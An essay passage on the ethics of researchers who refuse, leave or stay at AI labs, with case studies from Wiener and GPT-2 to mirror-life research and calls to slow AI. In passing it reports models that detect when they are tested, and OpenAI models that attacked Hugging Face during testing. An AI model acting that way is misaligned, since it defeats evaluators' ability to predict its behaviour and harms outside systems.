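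The danger no longer looks remote, so a pretraining researcher in 2026 is in different circumstances from those Hinton described. If someone in that position carries on without a good justification and the work contributes to a disaster, remorse would be the right response, though there might be no survivors to feel it. If the work turns out to be harmless, reporters probably won't ask about it, but the researcher will have taken the same risk and been lucky.

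## Refusing, leaving, staying and speaking out

Someone who comes to think their work is dangerous can turn down the next project, hold back results, quit, try to change things from inside, move to safety work or warn the public. Many people do several of these. Rotblat might have warned his colleagues when he left Los Alamos if the intelligence chief had not forbidden him to explain why he was leaving.

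### Wiener turns down a request

During the Second World War, the MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote a report on the mathematics of predicting where an aircraft would be when a shell reached it. After the war, a guided-missile researcher at a large aircraft company asked him for a copy. Wiener refused in a letter that *The Atlantic* published in January 1947 as "A Scientist Rebels". He wrote that the atomic scientists had ended up giving unlimited power to the people they trusted least. He thought guided missiles could only kill foreign civilians indiscriminately, and he did not expect to publish any more work that might do damage "in the hands of irresponsible militarists".

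Wiener's refusal can hardly have slowed work on the missile. He admitted in the letter that the researcher could get the report elsewhere with some effort, and it came out as a book in 1949. The Soviet mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov had published much of the same theory in 1941. Wiener's letter mattered because he was famous and made it public. Most people who turn down a job do so in private, and the employer offers it to someone else.

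Refusing still has some advantages over quitting later. People who never take the job don't come to depend on the salary, and they don't have to judge the project while working among colleagues who believe in it. But refusal works best when the harmful use is obvious. Wiener knew who wanted his report and why, while someone who improves general-purpose software usually doesn't know who will use it or for what.

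Wiener took a more useful step in August 1949, after a large company asked his advice about automatic control machinery. He wrote to Walter Reuther, the head of the American car workers' union, and warned him that such machines would put a great many people out of work. He did not want to help in "selling labor down the river", and he offered to back the union whether it sought a share of the profits from the machines or tried to suppress the ideas. A toolmaker can seldom ask everyone who will bear a risk, but Wiener at least told some of them while they could still act.

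### Holding back results

In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the full version, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce spam and fake news. In August two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own model of the same size. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November. OpenAI had gained nine months at most, and critics had accused it of seeking publicity. GPT-2 turned out to be fairly harmless, so the episode is better evidence of how quickly others can copy a result than of whether a delay would help with a more dangerous model.

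An employee has less freedom to withhold a discovery than a company does. Results belong to the lab, which can use them in its next model even if rivals never see them. A pretraining researcher who discovered a much cheaper method and told nobody would be deceiving the employer who was paying for the work. Anyone who feels the need to hide a result like that should probably resign. Independent inventors such as Matuschak can hold an idea back without lying to anyone.

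### Coxon leaves Anthropic

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of pretraining research. The Korea Times reports that he had spent most of that time at OpenAI and moved to Anthropic because he considered it more cautious. On 8 September he wrote on X that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). He thought Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but had trapped themselves in a race.

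In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* the next day, he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but he expected the pressure to force it to cut corners or skip steps in its oversight. He thought people sometimes used an exaggerated fear of OpenAI or China to justify pushing ahead. He also said models now detect when someone is testing them and reason about it, which makes it harder to predict from a test how they will behave afterwards.

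Anthropic's employees have to stay for six months before any of their shares vest, and Coxon left after four. The company was preparing to go public, and Nolan reported that its valuation might approach $2 trillion, so the shares he gave up could have been worth a great deal. That makes it hard to dismiss his warning as an attempt to raise Anthropic's share price. He still holds shares in OpenAI, so anyone who thinks talk of extinction helps AI companies could suspect him of trying to raise their value instead. But he was calling for restrictions that would hurt both companies, and he had criticised OpenAI more harshly than Anthropic. Other researchers who resigned over safety had usually worked for years first, so their shares had presumably vested.

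Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, gives Coxon credit for the shares but finds his warning too vague to act on. He did not name a project to shut down, publish any emails or propose a law. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear", which she expected to lead to terrible policy. Ian Krietzberg, who covers AI for *Puck News*, said Coxon was not really blowing the whistle, because he revealed nothing about either company that outsiders did not already know.

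Krietzberg's description is accurate, but it is not much of a criticism. Coxon told Axios that he had seen no wrongdoing of the kind a leaked email could prove. He objected to the project itself, and that objection doesn't depend on evidence of misconduct. He also mentioned remedies, since he believes that no company can responsibly build AI that surpasses humans without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. Forlini is right that this gives legislators little guidance, and a researcher with three years' experience could surely have said more about what a government should inspect.

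A more awkward objection is that Coxon may have quit just when a worried insider could matter most. He told *WIRED* that colleagues call the next year or two "crunch time for humanity", according to *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026). But after four months he had little say in how the company used its models, and staying would mostly have meant doing more pretraining to make them more capable.

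He asked lab researchers whether they wanted to start training a superintelligent system without a rigorous understanding of its mind, and whether they should keep their heads down "because 'it's happening anyway'" or "take this moment to call for different conditions". He did not tell everyone to quit, and people can call for different conditions without resigning. Doing so is easier in a group. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed the July call for a coordinated slowdown, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). A lab would find it much harder to replace several hundred signatories than one.

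His post had more than 150 million views within two days, and Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who both still worked at Anthropic, publicly supported it. That weekend Amodei published a 3,800-word essay urging the industry to slow the development of its most advanced systems, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported the essay. Coxon's post may not have prompted these statements, because OpenAI's chief scientist had called for caution before it appeared and Amodei had signed the July call himself.

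### Leaving a safety job

On 14 September Bilal Chughtai announced on X and LinkedIn that he had left Google DeepMind. He wrote that he had watched AI develop from inside Google, was very worried about where it was heading by default, and sincerely thought it might kill everyone, according to 凤凰网's *又一位研究员发布离职警告 谷歌前员工：AI可能害死所有人* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. A colleague, Josh Engels, also left. Kanchwala (2026), in *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'*, reports that Engels thought advanced systems could cause serious harm within five years.

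Chughtai had worked on safety and alignment, so when he left, Google lost some of the work meant to reduce the danger, whereas Anthropic lost some of the work that was adding to it when Coxon left. Someone who leaves a safety job therefore needs a better plan for what to do next, and Chughtai had one. His LinkedIn profile lists BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that teaches people about AI safety, and he said he was still optimistic that AI could be developed safely. The field will have gained if he trains dozens of people who go on to do good work, but it may have lost if the best experiments require access to a frontier lab's unreleased models.

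Alex Turner, another DeepMind safety researcher, tried to change the company before he left it. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, published under the name turntrout, he accuses the company of breaking a promise from its founding by selling AI to the armed forces without ruling out its use in autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. He worked for months to stop this, and says that powerful ethicists and institutions chose to stay silent. This was a hard test of what an insider can achieve, because he was asking Google to turn down a government customer. A researcher who asks for another week of testing may do better, but slowing down a frontier lab in the middle of a race would require a delay of far more than a week.

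### Carlsmith joins

When Joe Carlsmith took a job at Anthropic in November 2025, he already believed most of what Coxon would later say. Carlsmith, a philosopher, had spent nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, much of it studying how AI might escape human control. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's entire future in double digits. He thinks there is a serious chance that Anthropic itself will cause or play an important role in human extinction or loss of control, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone alive.

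Carlsmith also thinks that nobody has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He spent much of a year on the most promising plan he could think of and concluded that it depended on getting lucky or getting AI systems to solve the problem. He thinks the medical and economic benefits don't currently justify the risk. He adds in a footnote that this is probably true even for someone entirely selfish, who would be safer if superintelligence arrived a few years later. If so, those racing to build it are acting against their own interests as well as everyone else's. He sees only one viable justification for building it, which is that somebody else may do so anyway, though he notes that people can abuse this argument when they really just "want to be part of the action".

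He was joining Anthropic to help write its model spec, the document that sets out how the company wants its model Claude to behave. He acknowledges a strong objection to the importance of this work, which is that a rule against taking over the world is easy to write, and most of the danger may come from models that disobey their rules. But he thinks a badly written spec could also lead to catastrophe, that the line between obeying and disobeying a spec is often unclear, and that a philosopher with his background could help.

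On balance he thinks Anthropic does more good than harm, though he is less sure than he would like to be. A frontier lab can study the most advanced models, publish evidence of dangerous behaviour, set an example for the industry and argue for regulation with unusual credibility. When he imagines the AI industry without Anthropic, he feels worse about it. In the footnotes he points out two weaknesses in this reasoning. It requires imagining what Anthropic's employees would otherwise be doing, and we should be wary of any story in which the company does the right thing even though it cripples its business.

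The second caution looks wise, because three months later Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. Amodei's calls for a slowdown fit Carlsmith's hopes better. His calls would be more convincing if Anthropic had given up more for them, but a company that supports rules for everybody, including itself, is still more useful than one that lobbies against such rules.

Carlsmith negotiated the right to publish his views on AI without Anthropic's approval, except when he is writing about his own work there. If he found he couldn't write freely, he would treat that as a strong reason to leave. He also planned to keep his finances arranged so that he could comfortably resign or see his shares lose their value. If he concludes that he made a mistake, he aspires to admit it and leave. But, like Joy, he left the decision to himself and named no event that would force it. He thinks a time may come when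 Anthropic should drop out of the AI race even if its competitors don't, and he wishes he were more confident that it would.

A reader commented that the post "reads as a full justification for not working at Anthropic", accused Carlsmith of "tying himself in knots", and thought he could do more good by campaigning for an international treaty. Another replied that Carlsmith simply disagreed about the relative strength of the objections. The treaty suggestion deserves a better answer than the post provides. Carlsmith argues that people should work on making AI safe as well as on restraining it, but he declines to explain how he compared this job with his other options. For someone so able to write and argue in public, that comparison matters more than whether Anthropic is good on the whole.

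### The case against joining

In *Debate*, Ben and Lawrence argued in 2024 about whether it is ethical to work for a company that makes AI more capable. They published the exchange on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss the dangers of AI. They were assigned sides at random, so neither was necessarily giving his own opinion. Ben, assigned to defend such jobs, gave four reasons for taking one.

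| Ben's reason for joining | What he requires | Lawrence's reply |
|---|---|---|
| To prevent the catastrophe | A concrete way of doing it, even with only a 10 per cent chance of success | Few people who join have one |
| To limit the damage, and perhaps resign dramatically | The strength to resist corruption | Very few have succeeded |
| To tell outsiders the truth from a senior position | Saying loudly and regularly that someone must stop the company | Nobody does this, and a lab that did could not have become so large |
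| To keep some power in good hands | A handful of very influential people | Most people who think they are in this situation are wrong |

Hubinger and Marks have since come closer to the third reason than anyone had when Lawrence wrote. One said publicly that his company had no plan for aligning superintelligence, and the other said that researchers still had no reliable way to align such systems. Neither publicly called for the company to be shut down, but well-paid insiders can evidently say alarming things in public.

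Lawrence allowed a narrow exception for people who met three conditions: their research needed a lab's unreleased models or enormous computing power, the lab gave them the freedom to do it, and they were unusually resistant to money and peer pressure. He thought almost nobody met all three. Labs prefer agreeable people, and he had seen some researchers produce less interesting work after joining one. Ben was more pessimistic about the alternatives. He guessed that the labs employed about 200 people on safety and policy, and did not think independent organisations had room for that many. He thought most of them would do better to go home and live a quiet life than to stay without a good reason.

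Some critics would advise every engineer against working at a frontier lab. They point out that companies use safety research to improve their products, as they did with training from human feedback, and that a respected safety team makes it easier to defend building the next model. Anyone a lab would hire as a researcher can probably do useful work elsewhere. These critics also doubt that staying at a lab to blow the whistle would work. A junior employee may never see the crucial evidence, and a whistleblower usually gets only one chance. The situation may also worsen gradually, without a single alarming moment, which makes it easy to keep waiting.

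Nobody can observe what would have happened without a particular piece of safety work, so people can easily deceive themselves about its effect. *What just happened?* makes this argument about safety staff at AI companies, whose incentives led to "extremely motivated reasoning" about what would have happened without them. People who stay away and believe they prevented harm by doing so face the same difficulty, but without the financial incentive.

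Ben's best suggestion was a personal board. Before joining a lab, someone would publish the limits they would not cross and choose three outsiders to meet every quarter. They would quit if two of the three told them to. Lawrence doubted that many people would agree to this or that a lab would hire anyone who did, but he and Ben both thought people should try it. The board improves on Carlsmith's and Joy's promises because the people deciding have no salary at stake. Someone turned away for having a board would also learn something about the lab.

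### Is it a disagreement about facts?

Ben and Lawrence found that they agreed in principle that joining a lab could be right. They also agreed that, of the thousands of people who had joined citing safety, fewer than ten had met any of Ben's conditions. They disagreed mainly about how many people could resist the incentives and how much good people could do elsewhere. Following a few hundred safety researchers for several years could in theory settle those questions.

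Suppose a doctor thinks private prisons should not exist. She can still take a job in one, treat the inmates and vote for a party that would close it, and hardly anyone would call her a hypocrite. But if the prison needs a doctor to keep its licence, and no other doctor will work there, her work keeps it open. The main disagreement about safety staff is a factual one about whether labs depend on them in the same way. If a lab would build the same models at the same speed without them, they can only help. If investors, regulators and nervous colleagues would object to a lab that had no safety team, then the safety team helps keep the lab going.

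A safety researcher's work probably both lowers and raises the risk of extinction to some degree. Suppose her work lowers the chance of extinction by two in a million, while the reassurance and useful by-products she provides raise it by one in a million. With 8.2 billion people alive, she saves about 8,200 expected lives by joining. Critics who withdraw their objection after accepting those figures disagreed with her about the facts, while those who still think she should refuse are relying on a principle.

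Lawrence's principle was that the world would be better if people did not do things they thought were bad, even for good ends. He admitted that this is hard to justify case by case, but thought it a sensible rule because people are good at finding exceptions for themselves. In a footnote on the principle, Carlsmith writes that, to a first approximation, a new employee strengthens whatever the institution already does, so people should expect to do harm by joining a harmful one. He adds that their own work can outweigh this harm, but that joining may still be wrong. He doesn't try to work out when. He relies on a fairly strong intuition that some of the people he knows at AI companies, including Hubinger, are right to be there, which won't persuade anyone with the opposite intuition.

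In another footnote, Carlsmith considers whether Anthropic should act as it would want every lab to act, which would mean not racing. He thinks this argument fails because some competitors say they will race whatever anyone else does, so Anthropic can't treat its choice as a choice for all of them. His reply applies to companies, but an individual still has to ask what would happen if everyone with doubts joined. Ben saw a danger in that, because if half a project's staff privately oppose it, the project has twice the staff it would have had without them. He thought people who oppose such an organisation should avoid supplying even 5 per cent of its resources.

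The principle is too strict if it forbids every contribution to a project that should not exist, because it would keep doctors out of bad prisons. It is more convincing when applied to people who do the objectionable part of the work. Carlsmith could be right to join and Coxon right to leave, even though they agree about nearly everything else, because Carlsmith went to write rules for Claude's behaviour and Coxon was making models more powerful. Carlsmith's reasons don't justify the work of a pretraining researcher, who would need to show that keeping their lab ahead makes everyone safer, or else move to a different job.

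Moving to safety work within the same company may be the easiest change to make, but Lawrence warned that a lot of safety work is ambiguous. People can label it safety or capabilities as they please, and financial incentives favour whatever sells. Changing teams makes little difference if the person still spends the day making the next product more useful.

### Codes and oaths

Professional codes support people who warn of danger. The 2018 code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main international society for computer scientists, requires members to report signs of risks that might lead to harm. The ACM says that if their leaders do nothing, it may be necessary to "blow the whistle", though careless or misguided reports can also do harm. The IEEE, an engineering society, requires its members to put public safety first, to disclose promptly anything that might endanger the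 public, and not to retaliate against people who report a violation.

On a plain reading, Coxon and Hubinger did what the IEEE code asks, and neither it nor the ACM code would have required them to resign. The ACM code also has a rule that fits AI closely. Under that rule, if nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its makers must reassess them frequently or not deploy it. But a rule about deployment does little to restrain a company that is still training and testing a system, and the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face did so during testing.

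The societies can expel a member who breaks the rules, but programmers don't need to be members to work, so expulsion threatens them much less than losing a licence threatens a doctor. In 2018 Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill gave ethical dilemmas to 63 students and 105 professional developers, and showed some of them the ACM code first. Seeing the code made no detectable difference to their answers. The code may still help someone who has already decided to object, since they can tell a manager that their profession requires it.

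Joy went further in his *Wired* essay, proposing that scientists and engineers adopt a code resembling the Hippocratic oath and have the courage to blow the whistle even at great personal sacrifice. Rotblat had suggested a voluntary oath, mainly for scientists starting their careers, in his Nobel Peace Prize lecture in December 1995. He praised a pledge that American students had written, promising to consider the ethical implications of their work before acting and not to use their education for any purpose "intended to harm human beings or the environment".

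Almost every AI researcher could sign that pledge with a clear conscience, since hardly any of them intend harm. The promise to consider the implications of their work is more demanding, but Coxon's former colleagues have considered them at length and mostly carried on. An oath for toolmakers would have to cover harm they foresee and specify who judges whether their justification is good enough. Even a vague oath might help a young researcher notice when they first make an excuse, especially if the people around them had sworn it too.

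### What speaking out costs

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly, left the company and refused to sign an agreement never to criticise it. He expected this to cost him shares worth about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. After journalists revealed the terms, OpenAI released former employees from them and let people keep their shares. His refusal succeeded partly because it concerned a specific clause that the public could read and the company could delete. Nobody can end the race to build AI that simply.

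People who speak out while still employed can lose their jobs. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

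The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak says the company told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside evaluator. He says talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. A company with dangerous technology needs rules about confidential information, and good motives don't entitle staff to ignore them. But a company could enforce such rules selectively against people who make trouble. The messages to METR, the policy, and evidence of how OpenAI has treated other employees who broke it would help settle the question. The worry about silence in the letter is reasonable in either case. A colleague who reads that three safety researchers lost their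 jobs in a dispute over what they told an evaluator may tell evaluators less.

The law offers limited protection to employees who speak out. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, bars frontier developers from punishing employees who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, but it covers only those whose job is to assess or manage such dangers. They must report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or particular people within the company, a list that doesn't include outside evaluators. SB 53 would have done little for Coxon, who worked on pretraining, had no specific incident to report and wanted to address everyone.

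## Relinquishment: giving up a line of research together

A toolmaker who stops alone usually leaves the work to someone else. Joy's main proposal in *Wired* was that everyone stop together, which he called relinquishment. He wanted people to "limit development of the technologies that are too dangerous ...".

### What Joy asked for

Joy arrived at relinquishment by ruling out the alternatives. Humanity could spread to other planets, but most people would have to stay behind, and those who left might take the danger with them. Humanity could also build defences. The engineer Eric Drexler had imagined an immune system for the biosphere, in which tiny machines would destroy dangerous ones, but Joy thought it might attack the biosphere itself.

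Joy thought relinquishment would need inspections. In his view, the more a forbidden activity looks like a permitted one, the harder it is to check. Governments could monitor nuclear tests because radioactivity is easy to measure. But companies were developing genetics, nanotechnology and robotics for ordinary customers, so inspectors would have to enter their laboratories and computer networks. He expected strong resistance to this loss of privacy and suggested giving companies new legal protection for their secrets.

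Joy never listed the knowledge that people should give up, and his proposal could mean several things. Under a moratorium, people stop the research for a limited time, usually until they have answered some question. A ban on a product forbids people to build or own it but lets them study it, while a ban on research forbids the study too. A limit on publication lets the work continue but restricts who can read the results, as Szilard tried to do with fission in 1939. Joy's words about knowledge suggest he meant a ban on research, the most demanding of these options.

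### The objections

The most obvious drawback of relinquishment is that people would lose benefits, including the medical treatments that Joy himself expected. He replied that people's material needs are limited, and quoted Thoreau's remark that people are rich in proportion to the things they can afford to let alone. This is a poor answer to someone whose cure depends on the forbidden research, though it is a fair one to someone who wants a faster computer.

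Others object that relinquishment would end freedom of inquiry. Joy valued that freedom, but thought common sense requires people to reconsider it if unlimited knowledge puts everyone in clear danger of extinction. This seems right, and societies already limit inquiry by forbidding some experiments on people. But those rules restrict the methods scientists use, while Joy would restrict what they learn. Somebody would have to decide what to forbid before anyone knew what the research would find.

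Countries and companies might also cheat. Joy's answer was inspection, supported by scientists who had sworn his proposed oath and would report violations.

Joy had no good answer to the worry that a ban would drive the work underground. Kurzweil pressed this point in his reply, warning that a broad ban would leave the technology to the least responsible people while everyone else lost the expertise to defend themselves. But Kurzweil accepted narrower limits, including a Foresight Institute guideline that nanotechnologists should not build machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment. So the two men disagreed mainly about how much to give up.

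### Biological weapons

Joy's "shining example" of relinquishment was the unilateral American decision to abandon biological weapons. In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give them up and do only defensive research, such as work on vaccines. The army destroyed its stocks over the next few years.

Joy explains that the United States gave up biological weapons because they took enormous effort to create but would then be easy for hostile states and terrorists to copy. American scientists were, in effect, making tools for their country's enemies. The United States also lost little by giving the weapons up, because it had nuclear weapons and many officers doubted that they could use germs reliably in battle.

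The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972. It bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling these weapons, but it doesn't ban research, and countries may keep dangerous germs for protective and other peaceful purposes. Joy's best example therefore bans only a product, which is much less than he was asking for.

The Biological Weapons Convention is very hard to enforce. A laboratory that makes vaccines needs much of the same equipment as one that makes weapons, and the convention has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Bill Joy proposed adapting the verification system for biological weapons to other technologies while diplomats were still negotiating that system. The talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft.

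The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its programme in secret. Much of the work took place in an organisation called Biopreparat, which looked civilian and employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth only in 1992. Former insiders have said Soviet officials assumed the Americans were cheating too. South Africa also ran a secret programme in the 1980s, as two biologists note in Think Global Health.

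The critics were right about cheating and about work going underground. But the American decision still made sense, because its reasoning didn't depend on Soviet honesty. If American scientists had continued to design better biological weapons, others would have had more to steal, and the Soviet programme would probably have been at least as large. No government now openly claims a right to such weapons, which is a real achievement, though we can't tell from this what governments do in secret.

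### Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and put it into bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to take DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters and insert it into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacterium escaped, and he postponed the experiment.

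In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would insert DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer. The request had no legal force, but laboratories appear to have respected it.

The pause lasted until February 1975, when about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most of the work, but riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and strains of bacteria too weak to survive outside them. According to ORF Middle East, these guidelines influenced the rules of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the system of biosafety levels that laboratories now use worldwide. The NIH could withdraw grants from scientists who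 broke its rules, but it had no such power over private companies.

Over the next few years the experiments proved much safer than people had feared, and the NIH relaxed its rules. In 1982 human insulin made by bacteria went on sale.

Asilomar is good evidence that a whole field can stop when its leaders ask it to. But the scientists gave up only a few kinds of experiment for several months, and most expected to resume them. Restraint became harder once scientists were competing to be first. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to copy the insulin gene, used a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH hadn't yet certified, and later destroyed the results.

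### Mirror life

Mirror life is the closest match to Joy's worry, because some of the scientists who gave it up had been working towards it themselves.

Many molecules are chiral, meaning they can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones. In a mirror bacterium, all of these molecules would have the opposite form. The bacterium could function normally, because its parts would still fit one another. Ordinary life could not evolve into a mirror bacterium, because it would have to reverse all its molecules at once, but people might eventually build one.

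The immune system recognises germs largely by the shapes of their molecules, so it may not recognise mirror-image versions. Bacteria regularly get through small breaks in the skin and gut. Immune cells usually detect them, cut up their proteins and display the fragments, which helps the body make antibodies. In experiments, mirror proteins have resisted this cutting and have not reliably triggered antibodies. A mirror bacterium might therefore multiply in the body with little to stop it.

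It would have few enemies outside the body either, because the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria couldn't infect it. It also wouldn't necessarily starve. The common gut bacterium *E. coli* can grow on nutrients that have no left- or right-handed form, so a mirror version could do the same. These nutrients exist in many natural environments and in animals' bodies.

In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science* in December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues argued that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence showed that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. The 38 authors, who included two Nobel laureates, could not rule out fatal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans. Engineers could make the bacteria depend on a nutrient found only in laboratories, but the bacteria might evolve to live without it, and other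 people could remove the dependence fairly easily. Mirror antibiotics might save some patients, but nobody could treat all the world's soils and oceans. The benefits were small by comparison, because chemists can make useful mirror molecules without a mirror cell.

Some scientists think the warnings about mirror bacteria are exaggerated. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, told Scientific American (*Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*) that a mirror bacterium would compete badly and probably wouldn't survive well. Ratmir Derda, a chemical biologist at the University of Alberta, points out that the human body has already evolved to detect mirror-image sugars (Futurism, *Unleash the Mirror Zombies*). If so, a mirror bacterium might provoke a stronger immune response than mirror proteins alone.

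Researchers can test part of this without building anything dangerous. Ireland (2026) reports in *Danger in the mirror* that Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, wants laboratories to check whether the immune system would fail to notice mirror bacteria. Ellington and Derda may well be right. But a mirror bacterium would offer little that people can't get in other ways, so even a small chance of catastrophe is enough reason not to make one.

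### The biologists who stopped

The first warning about mirror organisms had little effect. In 1992 scientists wrote in *Science* that these organisms would have "built-in immunity to attack from normal life" and that people should think about this before making them. In February 2019 about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest exciting, high-risk projects for the US National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria were among their favourites, according to MIT Technology Review's *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*. The foundation then gave $4 million to a group that included Neal Devaraj of the University of California, San Diego, and Farren Isaacs of Yale. Dillon's *Researchers ‘Handed’ $4M to Boot-Up Mirror Cell Synthesis* describes their plan to design, build and safely deploy mirror cells. Funders in China and Europe supported related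 work.

Devaraj and Isaacs signed the 2024 warning, as did Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist who had also been excited by the idea. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Make Mirror Life*, she changed her mind partly because of experimental data suggesting that mirror molecules evade the immune system. She helped recruit other scientists and publish the warning rather than quietly dropping the work. Most of the warning's authors had at first doubted that the danger was serious.

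In 2025 two of the authors wrote in Think Global Health that, as far as they knew, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. After a meeting at Asilomar that February, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement against making mirror life unless future research showed convincingly that it would not pose severe risks. Several American funders have refused to fund such work. An ethics committee of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, recommended a worldwide moratorium. But scientists and funders have mostly restrained themselves, and Fady is disappointed that the major scientific bodies have not imposed a moratorium on work that leads directly to mirror life.

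It is impressive that these researchers gave up the goal of making a mirror bacterium at least a decade before anyone could have reached it, but they gave up much less of the work that leads to it. Making one would require mirror molecules and a method for assembling a living cell from separate parts. Adamala and colleagues want most research on both to continue, and Quanta Magazine reports that Adamala's own laboratory has since built a synthetic cell, though not a mirror one, that can divide in two. She has good reason to continue, since biologists can use synthetic cells to learn how life works. But anyone who accepts the warning still has to decide which of the remaining tools are too dangerous to make.

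### Where to draw the line

The scientists disagree mainly about the mirror ribosome. A ribosome is the part of a cell that makes proteins, and a mirror version would make mirror proteins far more easily than chemists can. Each row in this table is more specific to a mirror bacterium than the one above it, by the earlier tests for enabling tools.

| What people would make | Main legitimate use | Who would stop them here |
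|---|---|---|
| Short mirror proteins, DNA and RNA | Drugs that last longer in the body | Almost nobody |
| A mirror ribosome | Making such drugs faster | Fady and some other scientists |
| A complete set of mirror genes or proteins | Little apart from building a mirror cell | Adamala and colleagues |
| A mirror bacterium | Manufacturing mirror molecules | Almost everybody |

WHO (2026) notes that some scientists regard the mirror ribosome as a red line. Fady would prefer that nobody made one, but could accept one if people used it only outside cells and never took the next step.

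The leading critic of early limits is Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China, whose group has been trying to build a simplified mirror ribosome since 2016. In *Nature*, Zhu (2025) stressed that a mirror organism is still far off. His group took nearly four years to make a single mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids, the units that make up proteins. A mirror cell would need hundreds or thousands of different components, and even a finished mirror ribosome of the kind he plans could make only small proteins. He compared a ban now to banning alternating current long before cities had electricity. He argued that stopping basic research over such distant dangers would also mean restricting much of physics, chemistry and computer science.

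Zhu proposed a checkpoint instead. Biologists would first have to assemble an ordinary self-replicating cell from parts taken from living things. Since a mirror cell would be much harder to make, governments would still have time to write rules after that.

A line drawn at the ribosome would threaten Zhu's own project most, so he has an obvious reason to think it premature. The researchers who work on synthetic cells and recommend leaving that research alone also have a stake in where the line falls. But Zhu knows the technical obstacles better than almost anyone, and his checkpoint names an event that other people can observe, which Joy's and Carlsmith's promises did not. The checkpoint needs to be more precise, though, because Adamala's dividing cell may or may not count, depending on how many of its own parts the cell has to make. Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe asks people who think it is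 too early for rules to say what signs would show that the time had come.

The case for an earlier line also depends on how many people could build a mirror cell. Suppose, for illustration, that any laboratory able to do it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing it in a given year. With ten such laboratories, the chance that at least one does so within twenty years is

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18 per cent.

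With 200 laboratories, it is about 98 per cent, even though each is as responsible as before. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) quotes a March 2026 warning from the UN's scientific advisory board that progress could make mirror life cheaper and simpler to create, and so increase "the range of actors who might attempt" it. A promise not to build the cell does not prevent this if the same scientists keep making the cell easier to build. On that argument, the mirror ribosome is a reasonable place to stop, at least until someone has tested the immune system's response. Stopping there would slow work on some drugs, which chemists can still make by other methods.

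No mirror organism exists yet. Glickstein (November 2026) estimated in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* that the first was still 10 to 30 years away.

### Three attempts to slow AI

In July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that they had asked for the tools to slow AI if this became necessary. News reports often described the letter as a call for an actual slowdown. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (ABC11, 2026), for example, said that the signatories had urged the government to slow AI development so that safety measures could catch up. The letter soon had more than 1,200 signatories, including senior executives at competing companies (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking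 for Washington's help*).

The request was sensible, since labs in a race need someone outside it to enforce the rules. But it put off the hardest decision, because the signatories could all want a way to slow down without agreeing on when to use it. By late September, President Trump was resisting calls for more government oversight, and Congress had done little.

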